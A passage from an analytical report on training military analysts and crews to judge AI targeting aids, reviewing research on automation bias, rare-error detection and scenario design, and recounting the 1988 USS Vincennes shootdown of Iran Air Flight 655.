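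The log also showed that six of the 11 students who accepted the false diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of these could not report correctly what the readings had shown. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis anyway. In the water tanker exercise, a record that the analyst called up the earlier footage would not prove that the analyst had noticed the well, so the instructor has to ask what the analyst saw.

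Practice with one type of error does not protect people from another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) looked at faults for which the aid raised no alarm. During training, one group of students met two such faults among ten, while another group was only told that the aid might fail. In the later test, 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned missed the first fault without an alarm, against 18 per cent of those with practice. The groups did about equally well on the second such fault, apparently because everyone had learned from the first.

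At the end of that test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students accepted it. Earlier practice with faults that the aid failed to report had made almost no difference. In the earlier research, people who had practised with false diagnoses did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because the two errors call for different actions. An analyst needs practice with tankers that the software labels as launchers, and separate practice with launchers that it does not label.

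The experiments produced very different results even though they used versions of the same simulator. In 2010 only 11 of 88 students accepted the false diagnosis. The 2010 students had to prove that they could find faults by hand before they used the aid, and they then checked nearly all the relevant readings, while the students in the 2008 experiment checked about 60 per cent of them. Skill at the manual task may partly explain the difference. If so, this is relevant to the question that Hawley and his colleagues left open, whether operators of automated systems must first learn the work with less automation.

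Operators may need more practice with aids that recommend actions than with aids that only describe the situation. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which pilots flew into icing conditions. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended a response. But when Manzey and colleagues compared three aids in their own study of 56 students, automation bias was no stronger with the more automated ones. Until the evidence is clearer, it would be prudent to give the fires officer, who receives a ranked list of weapons, at least as much practice with system errors as the analyst.

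Checking was easier in the simulator than it is in a war, because the readings that exposed a false diagnosis were always correct and a few clicks away. In a war, an analyst may have no second image of the truck and no drone near enough to take one. Training can then help only by teaching the analyst to pass the nomination on as unverified, and that works only if the next person in the chain is willing to wait.

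### Rehearsing good habits

Trainers can also make people practise using a system well. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, note that people like to choose when to use automated support but seldom choose well, and that they usually decide on too little evidence. Their participants studied how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. The researchers first required them to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid, then let them decide how much evidence to collect and whether to use the aid.

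Once the trainees were free to choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required. They still performed better than in trials without the aid, but that comparison does not separate the effect of the training from the benefit of having help, so the result is only promising. A trainer could require new analysts to open a second source for every nomination for some weeks, then lift the rule. Some of the habit would probably fade, as it did with the ships. The method is interesting mainly because it counters under-use of an aid, which practice with errors could make worse.

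Operators also need to know how far to rely on their own judgement. An analyst who is 60 per cent sure that a truck is a tanker should usually accept a conflicting label from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time in such conditions, but an analyst who is justifiably 99 per cent sure should not. This comparison only works if analysts judge their own certainty accurately, and people tend to be overconfident.

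*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an attempt to correct this. In the experiment, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. In the first round, they learned the right answer after each judgment. They classified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly, but almost half of their estimates were near-certain (at most 10 per cent or at least 90 per cent). They then practised with predictions from an image classifier that was right about 94 per cent of the time, and finally took a test without it.

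The researchers showed three groups the same classifier's output in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 100 per cent, and a third saw only the predicted category. Calibration improved in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other two. In the group that improved, the squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often they were right fell from 0.063 to 0.041, so a typical gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20.

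Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, so the cautious display seems mostly to have taught people to claim less certainty, not to recognise cells better. That is still useful to an analyst who has to decide whether a doubt is worth reporting. But if trainers showed cautious figures on a targeting system, analysts would also learn a false figure for the system's reliability, so the exercise would have to be kept separate from lessons on the real software.

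### West Point cadets and the public

Most of these experiments used students and members of the public, and only one involved future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier and five harder test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

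Participants gave a first answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained for such conditions or still in testing. They could then keep or change their answer.

The public sample came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, who in 2022 gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China. In that larger group, automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew a lot. Kahn and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they have learned. Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. Still, the pattern is a concern for a force that relies on short introductions to AI, which provide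 a little knowledge.

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets followed wrong AI advice, an error called automation bias, less often than the public did. It occurred in 3.9 per cent of the cadets' rounds (20 of 516) and 9.0 per cent of the public's (143 of 1,592). These totals include all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Automation bias could not occur when the advice was right, so the percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it.

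The second pair of figures comes from a statistical model of the 870 easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it. The model predicts that cadets would follow the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (uncertainty range 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). The ranges do not overlap. Because about half of all the advice was wrong, halving the denominators in the simple count gives almost the same result, 7.8 and 18.0 per cent. The second pair is the better guide for a commander who wants to know how often an operator will follow wrong advice.

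Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. But these figures almost certainly include many cases in which the AI's advice matched the participant's own answer. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so someone who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse.

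In many of the rounds counted as aversion, the cadets' first answer very likely already matched the advice. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and the researchers counted aversion in 229 of those. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 229 of the 258 rounds, yet the same cadets got 77 per cent right in practice. At that rate, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 60 times. They changed their answer about 29 times, so they would have accepted roughly half of the useful corrections. This is only an estimate, because the time limit may have made them less accurate than in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Their counts do not establish how common aversion was, or whether cadets and the public differed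 in it.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more solid, but it is not evidence that training caused it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and cadets were much better at the task from the start. They got 77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, which is close to chance. People who can recognise an aircraft have less reason to rely on advice. The model adjusts for skill, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of it. If lessons about AI explained the difference, one would also expect knowledge of AI to predict who followed wrong advice, but in the model it did not.

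Timing also matters, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI tools. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered in return for a tiny course credit. The task could not reveal omission errors, because participants never had the chance to correct something the adviser had failed to mention.

Cadets appeared to calibrate their trust in the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Paying attention to a system's test record is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as the kind of justified confidence that West Point tries to teach. In the experiment, though, the adviser was wrong equally often under both descriptions,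 so the description did not indicate how reliable the advice was.

The advice was right only half the time on questions with two possible answers, so anyone who ignored it would have lost nothing. A general reluctance to change one's mind would therefore have looked like good judgment, but the same reluctance would lead to mistakes with a system that is right 95 per cent of the time. Better systems also increase the risk that people rely on them too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Operators of a good system may therefore do worse than the cadets' 8.3 per cent.

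Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes beyond what the experiment can support. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that the results suggest training to reduce automation bias could be effective, and that the cadets' own training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Reducing both kinds of error

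None of these experiments shows that training lowers over-reliance and under-reliance at the same time. Reichenbach and colleagues reported how many students accepted a false diagnosis but not how many rejected a correct one, so some of the improvement could have come from students becoming more suspicious of the system in general. Decision times did not change and the checks were nearly complete, which is some evidence against that explanation. Bahner and colleagues did not even reduce both forms of automation bias with one type of practice. Kahn and colleagues suspect that over-reliance and under-reliance need different remedies.

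Correcting over-reliance may cause under-reliance, and vice versa. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had never used an automated aid tended to trust it, sometimes too much. After working with it, they relied on it too little, even when it outperformed them. The researchers eliminated this under-use by continuously showing participants how the aid's performance compared with their own.

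An instructor could do the same with target nominations, since in an exercise somebody knows which ones are wrong. After each block, the analyst would see how many errors they had accepted, how many good nominations they had rejected, and what would have happened if they had accepted every label. The careful analyst from the table would learn that they had rejected 30 bad nominations and 38 good ones, and could review the 38 good ones to see what had looked suspicious.

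An armed force could test this on its own trainees. It could randomly assign new analysts to a briefing alone, practice with system errors, or practice with system errors and comparative scores. Some weeks later, it would give everyone the same 1,000 nominations and count the wrong ones they accepted and the correct ones they rejected. To measure omissions, it would also need unlabelled footage containing a few launchers. If a course reduced only the number of wrong nominations accepted, the trainers would still have to find out whether the analysts had become better at recognising launchers or were just rejecting more nominations.

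## Whether training scenarios can be representative

A trainer can draw conclusions about the real job from 1,000 practice nominations only if the practice resembles the job in the ways that matter. Trainers call such practice representative, which can mean at least three things. An exercise can give operators the same *cues* as the job, such as the images, labels, reports and delays they work from. It can require the same *decisions*, with the same options and time limits. Or it can match the job's *frequencies*, so that wrong labels, snow and friendly aircraft appear as often as they do in service.

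An exercise can meet one of these standards and fail another. The Patriot crews of 2003 had practised the decision to fire, but their training included neither the cues of Iraqi weapons nor the false alarms they would meet in Iraq. The table compares four exercises that a trainer might give the analyst who checks vehicle labels.

| Exercise | Same cues | Same decision | Same frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
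| Sort 100 stored images, picked at random from last month's work, into launchers and other vehicles | Mostly | No, the analyst cannot ask for another drone pass | Yes |
| Talk through a nomination with the targeting staff over a paper map | No | Yes | No |
| Review 100 nominations on the real software, 20 of them wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sit beside a colleague for a real shift and judge every case in parallel | Yes | Nearly | Yes |

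A real shift is closest to the job, but the analyst may learn nothing about errors from it. If one nomination in 200 is wrong and a shift has 50 nominations, more than three-quarters of shifts will contain no wrong nominations.

### Egon Brunswik and the sampling of situations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik worked on this problem in the 1940s and 1950s. He was concerned with experiments rather than training, but both involve watching people in a few situations and drawing conclusions about other situations. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his objection to the standard experiment, in which a researcher varies one or two factors and holds the rest constant. Brunswik thought this broke up the combinations of factors that occur in life. He proposed *representative design*, in which researchers sample situations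 from the environment they want to draw conclusions about, much as pollsters sample voters. For a study published in 1944, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks, stopping her at random moments in 180 situations that nobody had arranged and asking her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond later stated the rule behind the method in *Representative Design* (1998): researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists followed this rule for people but ignored it for situations, which Brunswik called a double standard. They would recruit hundreds of participants to judge the character of one person, then report how well people judge others in general.

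Training can also rely on too few scenarios. An army that puts 500 analysts through the same five scenarios will learn a lot about how they handle those five, but little about how any of them would handle a sixth. Some of the evidence on practising with errors has the same weakness. The 2010 Berlin experiment, for example, assessed 88 students by how each handled one final false diagnosis.

A designer must choose a population of situations before sampling from it. Brunswik admitted that he had not defined one precisely for his 1944 study. A trainer could choose last month's nominations, all nominations in one theatre of war, or those of a war that has not begun. Hammond dismissed vague claims that an experiment reflects "real life" and wanted researchers to name the variables that would change the result if ignored. For vehicle labels, these might include terrain, weather, the age of the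 image, the sensor, the enemy's camouflage and the software version.

Designers can make scenarios representative without using real cases. Hammond distinguished substantive sampling, which takes situations from the job itself, from formal sampling, which creates situations with the same statistical properties, such as the number of cues, how they vary together and how well each one predicts the truth. In a 1987 study that Dhami and colleagues describe, 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 roads from ten cues such as lane width. The researchers took most of the cue values from highway department records and knew each road's accident rate.

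A designer of targeting exercises could build scenarios from system logs in a similar way. If cloud and old imagery usually occur together in the logs, they should usually occur together in the exercise. Trying every combination of conditions is not a good alternative, because ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, including absurd ones such as deep snow in a desert heatwave. But unlike accident records, logs from a war describe an enemy who can deliberately change the cues analysts rely on. An enemy who learns that analysts associate a round rear section with water tankers can add a round rear section to a launcher and mislead anyone who learned the cue from earlier cases.

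### How many cases it takes to include a rare failure

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each case, independently of the others, the probability that it occurs at least once in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases, the probability that a course of 100 scenarios drawn at real frequency includes it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. Raising that probability to 95 per cent would take 2,995 cases, or about 60 shifts at 50 nominations each.

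| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 100 cases include it | Cases needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | 299 |
| 1 in 200 | 39.4% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 29,956 |

These figures are for a single encounter, and people rarely learn much from one example. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 failure at least three times, an analyst would need about 6,300 cases. There is also more than one kind of failure. If there were 20 kinds, each occurring once in 1,000 cases, a set of 2,995 cases would have only about a 36 per cent chance of including all of them.

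An error that occurs once in 1,000 nominations would still matter in a war, since it would occur about 13 times among the Iran war's 13,000 targets. Designers therefore deliberately add errors to exercises. An exercise with 20 wrong nominations in 100 has 200 times as many as that rate would produce, which is unrealistic but gives the analyst errors to practise on.

### Why people miss rare targets

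Designers have another reason to include errors more often than they occur on the job. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants in an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7 per cent of target objects when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports a simulation of video surveillance, supported by the Army Research Laboratory, in which people missed about 45 per cent of threats when two appeared in two hours.

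An analyst looking for launchers in unlabelled drone footage is doing very similar work. Checking the software's labels is less similar, because a yellow box marks where to look. But the analyst is still looking for something rare, a wrong label among many right ones.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how the rarity of targets affects people's ability to detect and willingness to report them. They measured *sensitivity* (how well people can tell a target from other things) separately from *criterion* (how much evidence people want before they report a target). When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence (a standardised shift of 1.80, with an uncertainty range of 1.46 to 2.14), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts,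 so the true average may be lower. Few of the studies tested rates below 1 per cent, though a good targeting system's error rate might be that low.

The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that being told repeatedly that nothing was there strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing. A course that copied real frequencies and gave feedback on every answer could therefore train analysts to overlook errors. Feedback after a block of cases had no reliable effect on the shift, although all the evidence on this came from one publication. This modestly supports giving analysts their scores after each block rather than after every case.

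The misses may also happen because people stop searching too soon or press "no" out of habit before they register what they have seen. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter shifts may help analysts more than better scenarios.

### Whether practice with frequent errors carries over

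Seeding an exercise with many errors can teach analysts to misinterpret a cue. Suppose that all the wrong nominations are water tankers, and that a round rear section is visible on 90 per cent of them but on only 2 per cent of real launchers. In an exercise where 20 of 100 nominations are wrong, about 92 per cent of the nominations with that feature will be tankers. At a real error rate of one in 200, only about 18 per cent will be. An analyst who had learned in class to reject such vehicles on sight would then be wrong about four times in five. The feature is still a good reason to look for more evidence, so the exercise should let analysts choose that response and give them credit for it.

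Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, measured this drawback with X-ray images of luggage. In their first study, 36 students trained on 400 bags, of which 100, 50 or 20 per cent contained a weapon, depending on the group. During training, the students who saw weapons more often found a larger share of them. All three groups then searched 100 more bags, 20 of which contained the same weapons as before. The groups found 71, 78 and 72 per cent of these weapons respectively, so the differences largely disappeared.

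A second study used new weapons in the final test. Students who had trained only on bags with weapons found more of the new ones, but they also raised the alarm on 42 per cent of harmless bags. That rate was 19 per cent for students who had trained with weapons in half the bags and 2 per cent for those who had trained with weapons in a fifth. With 80 harmless bags in every 100, that is about 34, 15 and 2 false alarms.

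The groups had also seen very different numbers of weapons, so in a third study Madhavan and colleagues showed everyone 100 weapons during training. All the groups now did about equally well at finding new weapons, but those who had never trained on a harmless bag still raised too many false alarms. The number of weapons seen may therefore have mattered more for detection than the proportion of bags that contained one. A designer can include many wrong nominations as long as there are also plenty of correct ones.

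Short bursts of frequent targets can also help people who already do the job. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Forbidden objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where they were rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group had tried seven remedies in the laboratory and that only bursts with feedback increased detection, though these also increased false alarms.

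A more recent experiment scattered the extra targets among the ordinary cases. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in only 10 per cent of the displays. The students found more of the rare Ts in the 250 ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 "probe" displays, each with a T and feedback afterwards, and they made almost no additional false alarms.

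But the benefit was narrow. In their next experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. When all the probes contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Later eye tracking suggested that this was because the probes led people to look earlier at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often, but not to examine more of the display before giving up. An analyst who practises on mislabelled tankers will probably get better at spotting tankers, but there is little reason to expect the same improvement with inflatable decoys. Similarly, practice with missing alarms had not protected Bahner's students from false diagnoses.

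Airports in many countries already use a version of this method. Software adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. Maven could insert false labels into an analyst's real work in the same way, but the risk would be much greater. If the analyst accepted a false launcher, the software would have to withdraw it before a fires officer assigned a weapon to it. Adding a second reviewer may work as well as inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

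It is unclear how long such improvements last. The first luggage experiment took about an hour and a half, including training, so it cannot show what students would remember a month later. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesion images, found that the effects of frequency and feedback carry over from one block of cases to the next. Effects that carry over so easily could also fade after a few blocks in which nothing happens. Bursts may therefore work better as a regular part of duty than as part of a course.

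Other research suggests that training at realistic frequencies is not the best way to learn. *Training Baggage Screeners* quotes a study that found people classified real cases better after training on idealised versions of them than after training on the real mixture. This is consistent with Brunswik's rule, which concerns what an observer may conclude from a sample, not how people learn best. A trainer could use clear, frequent errors for practice, then test operators on a separate set of cases at realistic frequencies.

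### Failures that nobody has listed

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer knows what to seed in a scenario. Someone had to know that tankers can look like launchers before anyone could calculate how many cases an analyst would need to see to encounter a tanker that did.

Designers can at least estimate how often errors missing from their list will occur. Alan Turing devised a method for this, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Designers count the kinds of error that appear exactly once in a random sample of cases, then divide by the number of cases to estimate the chance that the next case will contain a kind of error not yet seen. If reviewers checked 10,000 nominations and found 12 kinds of error that each occurred once, they would expect about 0.12 per cent of future nominations to contain a new kind of error, or roughly 16 in a campaign of 13,000 targets.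 The method can't identify what these errors will be, and it works only while new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which stops being true when a force moves to another region.

In 1986 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied how people run complex systems, gave three reasons why normal training and operations may not prepare people for extreme situations. Some faults lie hidden in the system, and nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. People can predict other faults but have never seen them happen, so a simulator can show only a guess at how the system would behave. Finally, an abnormal event becomes routine once crews have rehearsed it often enough in training.

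If Hawley is right that interference between radars caused the false missile track of April 2003, it began as a hidden fault. An engineer who suspected interference beforehand would still have had to guess what crews would see on their screens. After the F/A-18 was lost, trainers could reproduce the track accurately. But a crew that had practised with it ten times would probably recognise a lone missile over central Iraq as the interference exercise and know what to do. Hawley and colleagues warn that people then treat the event as one isolated fault that somebody has found and corrected. Repetition causes this problem, so adding more scenarios does not solve it.

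The Defense Science Board recommended that the Army train Patriot crews on confusing and complex scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises", events the crew has not been told to expect. Hawley and colleagues agreed but thought that adding the anomalies of 2003 to exercises would not be enough. In their view, each surprise has to represent a class of possible anomalies, including some unlike anything crews have seen.

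It is difficult to choose the class of failure that a scenario should represent. On a narrow description of the Tornado failure, the software mistook a descending jet for an anti-radiation missile, and a course based on that would teach crews about descending jets. A broad description, such as "the system can be wrong", covers every failure but gives an operator nothing to look for. A more useful description would be that a failed check looked like evidence of an enemy. The jet did not answer the identification query because its equipment was faulty, and an enemy missile would not have answered either. The same description fits an analyst who sees no reports of civilians in a village because no sensor has looked there. In both cases, the operator or analyst can find out whether the check was working.

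A trainer could then test whether people had learned to recognise the class of problem or only the example. A crew might practise with silent aircraft and later face an exercise in which a gap in sensor coverage made a village look empty. If they caught only the silent aircraft, they would have learned another drill. The trainer would have to hold back some examples for these tests and replace them regularly. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start playing to win. At that rate, a crew that trained every week would need about 18 scenarios a year.

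If every exercise contains a surprise, trainees will also expect one and look for it, much as the students who had trained only on bags with weapons later suspected harmless bags. Most exercises should therefore contain no unusual failure, even though an uneventful exercise takes as much staff time as any other.

### When the model and the scenario writer have the same blind spot

Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot's software applied, so a trainer could in principle read them to see what they would misclassify. A machine-learning model learns from examples, and its weak spots are the situations those examples don't cover. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. Models that predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020,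 when the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators cannot always tell that a model has got worse.

Scenario writers also work from past examples. They may use the same image archive and consult the same experts as the developers, so the situations they fail to imagine are likely to be ones the model was not trained on. Suppose the writers overlook 10 per cent of the kinds of situation that occur in a war, and the model performs badly in 10 per cent. The scenarios would cover nine tenths of the situations the model handles badly if the two sets were unrelated, but none of them if the sets were the same.

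If an exercise uses images on which the developers trained the model, the software will make fewer mistakes than it would on new images. Operators would then learn to trust it more than they should, even if the images are realistic. Trainers can avoid this by using images that the developers have never had, preferably from another place or season. They need to ask for these early, before the developers use everything available.

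Software updates also make scenarios obsolete. An exercise that replays recorded output keeps showing mistakes that the current version no longer makes. An exercise that runs the current version live may no longer produce the error it was built around, such as a mislabeled tanker. Even without an update, language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

After each update, a trainer could rerun the whole library and sort the scenarios by whether the software still fails, has improved or has got worse. That would be fairly quick, but it would not reveal new errors outside the library. By the earlier arithmetic, a trainer would need 2,995 cases with known answers to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting a new failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases. At 33 cases a day, checking them would take the whole of the 90-day update cycle that the 18th Airborne Corps used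 for Maven.

Trainers can still use a mistake that the developers have corrected as an example of a type of error, provided they tell analysts that the current version no longer makes it. Otherwise analysts will waste time guarding against it and may trust the software too little.

### Where new scenarios can come from

Test failures are the most direct source of training scenarios. They are mistakes the real system made, and testers usually know the right answer. Hawley and colleagues want developers to push a system beyond the conditions in which it works and then train operators in the situations where it failed. Before 2003, testers found a misclassification by the Patriot system, but the Army left it out of training. But tests cover only the conditions testers think to try, so trainers still need other sources.

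Scenarios based on past incidents preserve the cues and pressures of a real decision, including combinations that a scenario writer would have thought too unlikely, such as a faulty transponder, missing radio links and a loose definition of a missile on the same night. Near misses are more common and kill no one. Hawley and colleagues note that air traffic control centres and nuclear submarine crews study theirs as signs that something is wrong with the whole system. Trainers could have built a scenario from a case in which a Patriot locked on to a friendly aircraft without firing, before anyone died.

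Studying incidents is not enough on its own, however. The Army found that Patriot crews who had studied the events of 2003 still made similar mistakes in tests. In targeting, errors can also go unreported because nobody notices them. If nobody checks what a missile hit, the analyst's mistake will enter the records as a success, and a library built from those records will contain the errors that were easiest to detect.

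A red team is a group that tries to make a system or plan fail, as an enemy would. Random sampling might need thousands of cases to reveal a one-in-1,000 failure, but a person who knows that the software identifies vehicles by shape can immediately test it on concrete pipes, tankers and inflatable launchers. The resulting scenarios can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. Red teams are most likely to find what the scenario writers missed if they come from outside the group that built the system and have different experience, perhaps as camouflage specialists or as drivers who have worked in the region.

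Generative AI could produce far more varied scenarios than human writers. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* proposes a system in which one language model acts as referee and another plays the enemy. The system would first write scenarios from structured files about known threats, then compare them with official descriptions and add variations and unexpected events. The design includes human review because such models can invent facts, contradict themselves and drift into unrealistic scenarios. The paper also notes that realistic public data on tactical situations is scarce.

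*Artificial Intelligence Comes to the Ranks* (2025) describes Marine Corps wargames in which algorithms play opponents that change strategy during the exercise, and work at the University of Southern California on generating scenarios in near real time. The article gives no figures on whether trainees make better decisions afterwards. Software can keep scenarios from becoming stale by quickly moving the same failure to another village, vehicle and season, but it is less likely to produce kinds of failure that are absent from the threat files.

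An artificial opponent's behaviour may also never have been compared with a real enemy's. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few combat models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. An exercise with a fluent and inventive opponent can feel realistic even if no enemy would behave that way.

Trainers can also prepare people for unknown failures by teaching them what is normal. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of safe items instead of weapons. They could then search simulated luggage effectively for threats, including those from varied categories that were hard to predict. Targeting analysts could similarly spend some weeks learning what farm traffic, building sites and water deliveries look like in a region. An analyst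 with that knowledge might question a vehicle that fits none of the failures on the trainer's list. Ordinary life is also the easiest thing to sample representatively, because there is so much footage of it. But an enemy may deliberately look ordinary, and an analyst new to the region may find ordinary things strange.

### What a commander can infer from exercise results

Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 nominations that the current software produced, drawn at random from the current theatre. The analyst catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 2 per cent of the right ones. The commander can reasonably expect similar results next week, apart from the effects of fatigue, fear and time pressure that the exercise did not reproduce. If trainers had added errors to the sample, the commander should expect a lower detection rate on duty, because people miss a larger share of errors when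 errors are rare (the prevalence effect).

These results would be weak evidence of performance in another theatre or with the next version of the software. They would also be weak evidence of how the analyst would handle kinds of error missing from the sample, even if the analyst had handled several surprises well, because the trainer chose those surprises. An enemy or an unusual combination of faults may produce something quite different. A commander who takes the unit somewhere new therefore depends on its operators to notice that the situation is unlike their exercises and to work out what to do.

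## Preparing for decisions on the use of force that nobody has foreseen

*Routine expertise* is skill in familiar kinds of situation, while *adaptive expertise* is the ability to recognise an unfamiliar kind and work out a response. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had routine expertise. The Navy rated the ship at its highest level of readiness, and both of the missiles it fired hit. But the ship's computers correctly recorded throughout that the airliner was climbing along its usual route.

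### The seven minutes before the missiles hit

Rear Admiral Fogarty compared the USS Vincennes crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats on the morning it shot down the airliner. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the air force. The crew also knew that an Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark a year earlier. After that attack, American commanders received new rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at.

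Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it unknown and assumed hostile. A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight, which Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, attributes to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the late departure.

At 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a military transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his equipment at the airport when the airliner took off, and it stayed aimed there for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew on. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the airliner's track on the large screen.

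A minute later the captain, William Rogers, told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer who had watched it climb jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. At 20 miles Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected a fighter's radar signals. Meanwhile a gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

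The aircraft was above 11,000 feet and still climbing when, at about 06:53, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. By the end he was shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed these reports on as fact without looking at the altitude on his own console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said later. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54, about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

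The inquiry never fully explained the false altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously reject or distort information that does not fit. Fogarty thought the petty officer might also have confused altitude with range. Cox attributes the error to a change in track numbers. The airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had given the old number to an American jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The ship's data support part of this account, since an operator briefly called up a track 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. But several other people remembered the airliner itself as low. One recalled it at 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away and said he had not been able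 to get that figure out of his mind, but the tapes show it at almost 13,000 feet.

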